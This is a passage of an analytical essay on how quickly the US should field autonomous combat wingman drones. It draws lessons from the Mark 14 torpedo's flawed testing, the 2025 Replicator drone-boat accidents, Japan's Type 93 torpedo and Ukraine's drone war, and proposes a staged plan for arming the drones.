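| Models of a light fighter | A manufacturer has a concept | Whether anyone will build it |

China is also working on software that lets drones cooperate. Asia Society's *PLA Watch 14* (2026) describes swarm tests by the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, in which one soldier controls many drones that divide the tasks among themselves. This is closer to mission autonomy than anything at the parade, but the swarm does not fly with a crewed fighter.

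None of these demonstrations included a wingman drone firing a missile or telling friend from enemy in a crowded sky. The United States has made missile firings public, but the targets were digital. China may have done more in secret, and it has little reason to publicise crashes, so outsiders can't be sure which country is ahead.

NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, wrote after the parade that China might be deploying stealth drones faster than the United States if China's claims were taken at face value. It also noted that in 2024 many Western analysts expected the FH-97 to enter large-scale service no earlier than 2029. The US Air Force expects its first CCAs around 2029 too. On those estimates neither country would have a long lead, although a war could start while only one of them had the drones.

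Overestimating China is also risky. In the race model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions. An air force may do the same in response to a Chinese drone that exists only as a mock-up.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, that it had never tested with a live warhead against a real ship. The torpedo was supposed to pass beneath a ship and explode under the keel, where there was no armour, when its exploder sensed the ship's magnetic field (Cox, 2017, *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, an official Navy history).

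Each torpedo cost about $160,000 in 2017 money, and the Navy could not build enough of them, so it tested them without destroying them. Engineers replaced the magnetic sensor with a camera that pointed upwards. They counted a test as a success if the torpedo passed under the target, even though the sensor that had to set off the explosion was not on board.

The tests also failed to reveal a fault in the depth control. The practice head was lighter than the real warhead, so practice torpedoes ran shallower than live ones would. The instrument that recorded the depth had the same design error as the torpedo's own depth gauge, so both gave the same wrong reading. The naval station that designed the torpedo also built and tested it, and no independent group checked the results.

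Submarine crews found the faults in combat, one after another.

| Fault | How the Navy confirmed it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| The torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep | Submarines fired torpedoes through nets in June 1942 | The Navy admitted the fault in August 1942 |
| The magnetic exploder often went off too early | Captains' reports and decoded Japanese messages | The Pacific Fleet switched it off in June 1943 |
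| The contact exploder often failed on a square hit | Drop tests and shots at a cliff in 1943 | Engineers fixed it by September 1943 |
| The torpedo sometimes circled back | Crews saw it happen | Engineers never completely solved it |

On 24 December 1941, 12 torpedoes fired by the USS Sargo all missed or failed to explode. The Navy later admitted that its torpedoes had a depth fault, but the last repair, to the contact exploder, came about 21 months after the Sargo's attacks, according to dates from NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site. The Naval Submarine League says the defects delayed the submarine campaign's effectiveness "for well over a year".

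The delay was partly because each fault hid the next. Nobody could tell whether the magnetic exploder worked while the torpedoes were running too deep. Because that exploder went off early, few torpedoes reached a ship's side, where the contact exploder's fault would have shown. A CCA could have the same problem. If its datalink keeps failing in early exercises, pilots will learn little about how well it identifies aircraft.

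The other reason was that the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed the crews. Some captains lost their commands. Hegseth's plan to learn from operators depends on developers believing them, and a supplier protecting a contract may be as reluctant to do so as the Bureau was.

By June 1942 Pacific submarines had fired over 800 torpedoes, worth about $128 million in 2017 money, with very little result. The missing tests, ten live shots at an old ship, would have cost about $1.6 million. If half the torpedoes were faulty, the chance that all ten would work was less than 1 in 1,000.

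Ten shots would probably not have revealed the tendency to circle, because it was much rarer. Circling was also the fault most dangerous to the Navy's own side. No American submarine is known to have sunk itself with a Mark 14, but in October 1944 a newer torpedo, the Mark 18, circled back and sank the USS Tang, which had fired it. Similarly, a few realistic trials of a CCA would catch the common faults but could easily miss a rare one that could kill a pilot.

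The Navy began designing the Mark 14 torpedo in 1931 and had ten years to test it, but skipped the live tests to save money, so it is not purely an example of hurry. The case supports the critics' demand for evidence more than it supports a slow schedule. Supporters of speed can also cite it, because by early 1944 the repaired torpedo was very reliable and did enormous damage to Japanese shipping.

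Distrust of a weapon can outlast its faults, as it did with a related torpedo, the Mark 13. American torpedo bombers carrying it suffered terrible losses at the Battle of Midway in June 1942 and scored no hits. The Navy then put more dive bombers and fewer torpedo bombers on its carriers. The Mark 13 had improved greatly by mid-1944, but Cox thinks the shift to dive bombers was one reason American aircraft sank disappointingly few ships in the Battle of the Philippine Sea that June.

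### The drone boats of 2025

In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, a $1 billion programme to buy thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. As the deadline approached, its drone boats had three serious failures in about three months.

More than a dozen boats running Anduril's software stopped during an exercise in May 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Law in Action, four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration.

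On 23 June, support boats were towing drone boats out of a Californian harbour with their autonomy switched off. One drone suddenly accelerated, overturned the boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. The Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" that started the engine, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

A book by the journalist Katrina Manson, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), explains what probably happened. Someone on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that released the safety lock on the drone's autonomy mode. In that mode the drone had to keep 80 metres away from every other object, but it was still tied to the towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side, and the captain had no way to take control. The 80-metre rule was meant to prevent collisions,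 but its designers had not allowed for the drone being towed, so it helped to cause the accident.

Engineers fixed the problem simply, by adding a physical button to block accidental commands and making the boats show clearly which mode they were in. A CCA needs the same protection on the ground, where people refuel it and load its missiles.

In July a boat stalled during another test, and while officials tried to fix its software, a second drone boat hit it and jumped over its deck. Reuters published video of the collision in August. A person with direct knowledge of the June and July accidents told Reuters that both resulted from software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. CCAs also combine one company's software with another's aircraft, though the A-GRA standard should make such failures less likely.

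After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris defended its product and said the person who sent the mistaken command did not work for the company.

Despite the hurry, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline instead of thousands, and Manson writes that its creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed boat. Still, nobody was seriously hurt, and the Navy found the faults in trials, as it should. Defense News (2026) reported that about a year later the Navy used the same type of boat in BALTOPS 2026, a large NATO exercise. The experience with the boats therefore supports testing early but gives little support to arming drones to meet a deadline.

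### When the US Navy rejected a dangerous technology

The best-documented case of excessive caution in the naval history covered here also involves a torpedo. In the 1920s, American, British and Japanese engineers knew that a torpedo that burned its fuel with pure oxygen would go farther and leave fewer bubbles. But pressurized oxygen explodes easily, and the American and British navies largely abandoned the idea. Japan continued, and by 1935 it had the Type 93, which could travel 22 nautical miles at 35 knots.

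In 1940 a Japanese informant described the Type 93 torpedo to the American naval attaché in Tokyo. The Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because it did not believe Japan could have built a better torpedo than its own, and it thought compressed oxygen was too dangerous to use. During the war, Type 93s sank seven American cruisers, nine destroyers and the abandoned aircraft carrier Hornet, and killed over 3,100 American sailors. Many of the crews had thought they were out of range.

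This is close to what Hegseth fears. A force rejected a technology because it was risky, a rival accepted the risk, and thousands of people died. It is also a reason not to read too much into the gaps in China's public record, because the Bureau had good information about a rival's weapon and did not believe it.

The comparison is limited because an American oxygen torpedo would not by itself have protected those ships. Captains who knew the Type 93's range could have kept farther away, so disbelief in that range may have led to more deaths than the late adoption of oxygen torpedoes did. The Japanese also trained for years to fight at night, while the US Navy had cut back realistic night training after seven destroyers ran aground in 1923.

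Japan also took its time, spending more than ten years on the Type 93 torpedo. It learned from several accidental explosions and tested live torpedoes against real ships. The weapon still endangered the ships that carried it. At Midway, the cruiser Mikuma suffered fatal damage when her own torpedoes exploded, while the Mogami, which had thrown hers overboard, survived. Japan had learned how large the risk to its own side was before accepting it, and critics of early deployment ask the Pentagon to do the same.

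Late adoption can do harm without leading to such a dramatic defeat. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, gives the example of laser-guided bombs, which were usable in Vietnam well before they were widely used. Long tests, disputes between the services and slow changes in doctrine caused the delay. She does not estimate how much harm it did.

### What Ukraine has learned by fighting

Ukraine provides the best evidence that a force can learn by using new technology in war. Its Delta system combines information from drones, satellites and other sensors to show commanders what is happening. According to Kreps, developers added features such as automatic target recognition while units were fighting with the system, and updates arrived in days instead of months. She also reports that AI-assisted coordination of small attack drones went from prototype to battlefield within one campaign.

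Combat also exposes bad equipment quickly. Ukraine's security service found that Anduril's Altius attack drones crashed and missed their targets, and Ukrainian forces stopped using them in 2024, according to TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports*. Anduril replied that such difficulties were typical of weapons development and did not mean its technology was flawed.

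Some mistakes took much longer to correct. Early in the war, Ukrainian soldiers used messaging apps such as Telegram to coordinate attacks because they were convenient. The government didn't ban Telegram on official devices until 2024, when it warned that Russia could use the app to track movements and aim missiles. This kind of mistake is harder to notice than a wrong label on a map, because soldiers may never find out that an enemy has been reading their data.

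Ukraine's sea drones have driven back Russia's Black Sea Fleet with little use of AI. Reuters describes them as mostly remote-controlled. The US Navy was trying something harder in California, with boats that could move in swarms without human command and cost up to a few million dollars each.

### Why cheap drones are an easier case

One CCA, at an estimated $30 million, costs as much as 120 Ukrainian sea drones at about $250,000 each. A one-way attack drone is destroyed even when it works, so if it fails, the force usually loses a cheap drone and a chance to hit the target. A CCA has to return, land near people and fly again, and if it fails in formation, it may kill the pilot flying beside it.

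Large numbers of flights also speed up learning. If a fault appears once in 1,000 flights, a force that launches 1,000 small drones a day will see it about once a day. A squadron that flies 12 CCA sorties a day will see it about once every 83 days, and may not recognise it the first time.

Ukraine's drones also face real jamming and a real enemy on every flight, while CCAs in peacetime face only what testers can imitate. This is the strongest reason to think CCAs would improve quickly in a war. It is also a reason to expect failures in the first weeks that testing had not revealed, which would endanger the pilots flying beside them.

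### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

Well-chosen examples can support either side. In *The Case for Caution*, Plummer (2025), a former Army officer, lists American military reforms that relied on technology that disappointed. Plummer chose these cases because they failed. In the 1950s the Army reorganised itself for a nuclear battlefield, and for nearly a decade it was less ready for the wars it might have to fight. In the 2000s it planned new formations around automated vehicles in a programme called Future Combat Systems. It cancelled the programme after spending tens of billions of dollars.

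Suppose that 100 weapons entered service quickly and 100 slowly, and that ten of the hurried weapons failed badly, while battles were lost because ten of the slow ones arrived late. A critic and a supporter of hurrying could each accurately describe ten disasters, but nobody could tell from those examples alone which policy was safer. A researcher would also have to count the successes, including weapons that worked so well that nobody wrote about them, and compare programmes of similar difficulty.

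The cases are better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they happen. The Mark 14 shows how a test can share a fault with the weapon, and the harbour accident shows how a safety rule can backfire in a situation nobody expected. Engineers can look for both problems in a CCA without knowing how common they are.

### Fielding the drones in stages

An air force does not have to choose between waiting for a finished drone and sending an unproven one into combat. It can give the drones easy, unarmed work first and add weapons and crewed aircraft as evidence accumulates. A plan for CCAs might look like this:

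| Step | What the drone does | Evidence needed before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scouts or acts as a decoy, unarmed and far from crewed aircraft | It behaves as planned when testers jam its link |
| 2 | Flies unarmed beside crewed fighters | It keeps its distance in hard, unplanned turns and rarely labels a friendly aircraft hostile |
| 3 | Carries missiles where planners have kept friendly aircraft out, with an operator approving each shot | Operators catch most of its remaining mistakes, even under jamming |
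| 4 | Carries missiles beside crewed fighters | Its failure rate stays acceptable after each software update |

The unarmed steps can produce much of the evidence needed for the armed ones. A scouting drone can record a label for every aircraft it sees, and engineers can compare those labels with what the aircraft really were. If 30 drones each flew 100 times a year and saw ten friendly aircraft per flight, they would produce 30,000 labels in a year. A test unit might need six years to fly as many realistic engagements.

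Those labels would be weaker evidence than 30,000 independent trials, because a drone may see the same aircraft many times from the same angle, and peacetime skies have little jamming. They would also have to come from one version of the software. Kreps wants every AI recommendation logged with its time, model version and supporting evidence, which would let testers sort the labels by version.

Plummer proposes a similar division. He wants the Pentagon to use AI now where it has proved effective, such as in logistics and data analysis, but to keep any AI system out of attacks until independent testers have tried to break it. He also wants field experiments to expose failures before the department commits to buying.

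In summer 2025, four Air Force officers, including Browne and Harp, argued in *Ready, Fire, Aim* that the move to autonomous combat aircraft was premature. They argued that AI cannot yet make sense of a confusing battle, that nobody can collect the training data for a war before it starts, and that simple deception defeats the software. Keeping the drones close to piloted aircraft solves none of these problems, they wrote, because extra drones with poor judgement would add sensors but not understanding.

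The officers' objection carries weight because they include test pilots who have flown stealth fighters and remotely piloted aircraft. Part of their evidence is out of date, since they cite the failure of self-driving cars and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities. Those taxis do not face an enemy, though, so the comparison still favours caution. If the officers are right, a properly staged programme would show it, because the drones would never pass step 2. The Air Force could still use them as decoys. The objection is much stronger against a programme that moves to the next step on a fixed date whatever the results.

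Limits on how a weapon is used also need testing. Before Midway, the Navy made torpedo bombers fly low and slow to protect the fragile Mark 13 torpedo. The rule made the aircraft easier to shoot down, and later tests showed that it also damaged more torpedoes because they hit the water at too flat an angle. Similarly, an untested rule that kept CCAs far from the fighters they were protecting could prevent collisions but leave the pilots without cover.

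Staging also has a drawback. If war began while the drones were at step 2, commanders would have to fight without the drones' missiles or skip a step. But they would at least know which evidence was missing, and could send the drones into areas without friendly aircraft.

### How far the American programme follows this course

The Air Force has tested the drones in stages, from solo flights to a large exercise with crewed fighters, and an operator has to approve each shot. The service has also learned from small trials before equipping a whole fleet. In July 2025 it planned to give 143 F-22s tablets and supporting hardware for controlling drones, at about $86,000 per aircraft, according to Asia Times. Test flights then showed the tablet's drawbacks.

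The Air Force has not waited for the same evidence before buying the drones. It ordered them into production before either type had fired a missile or flown with an F-22. It describes the first 150 as combat-capable and has not announced a period of unarmed service for the first squadrons. Its public plans give dates and numbers of aircraft, but no test result that would make it stop.
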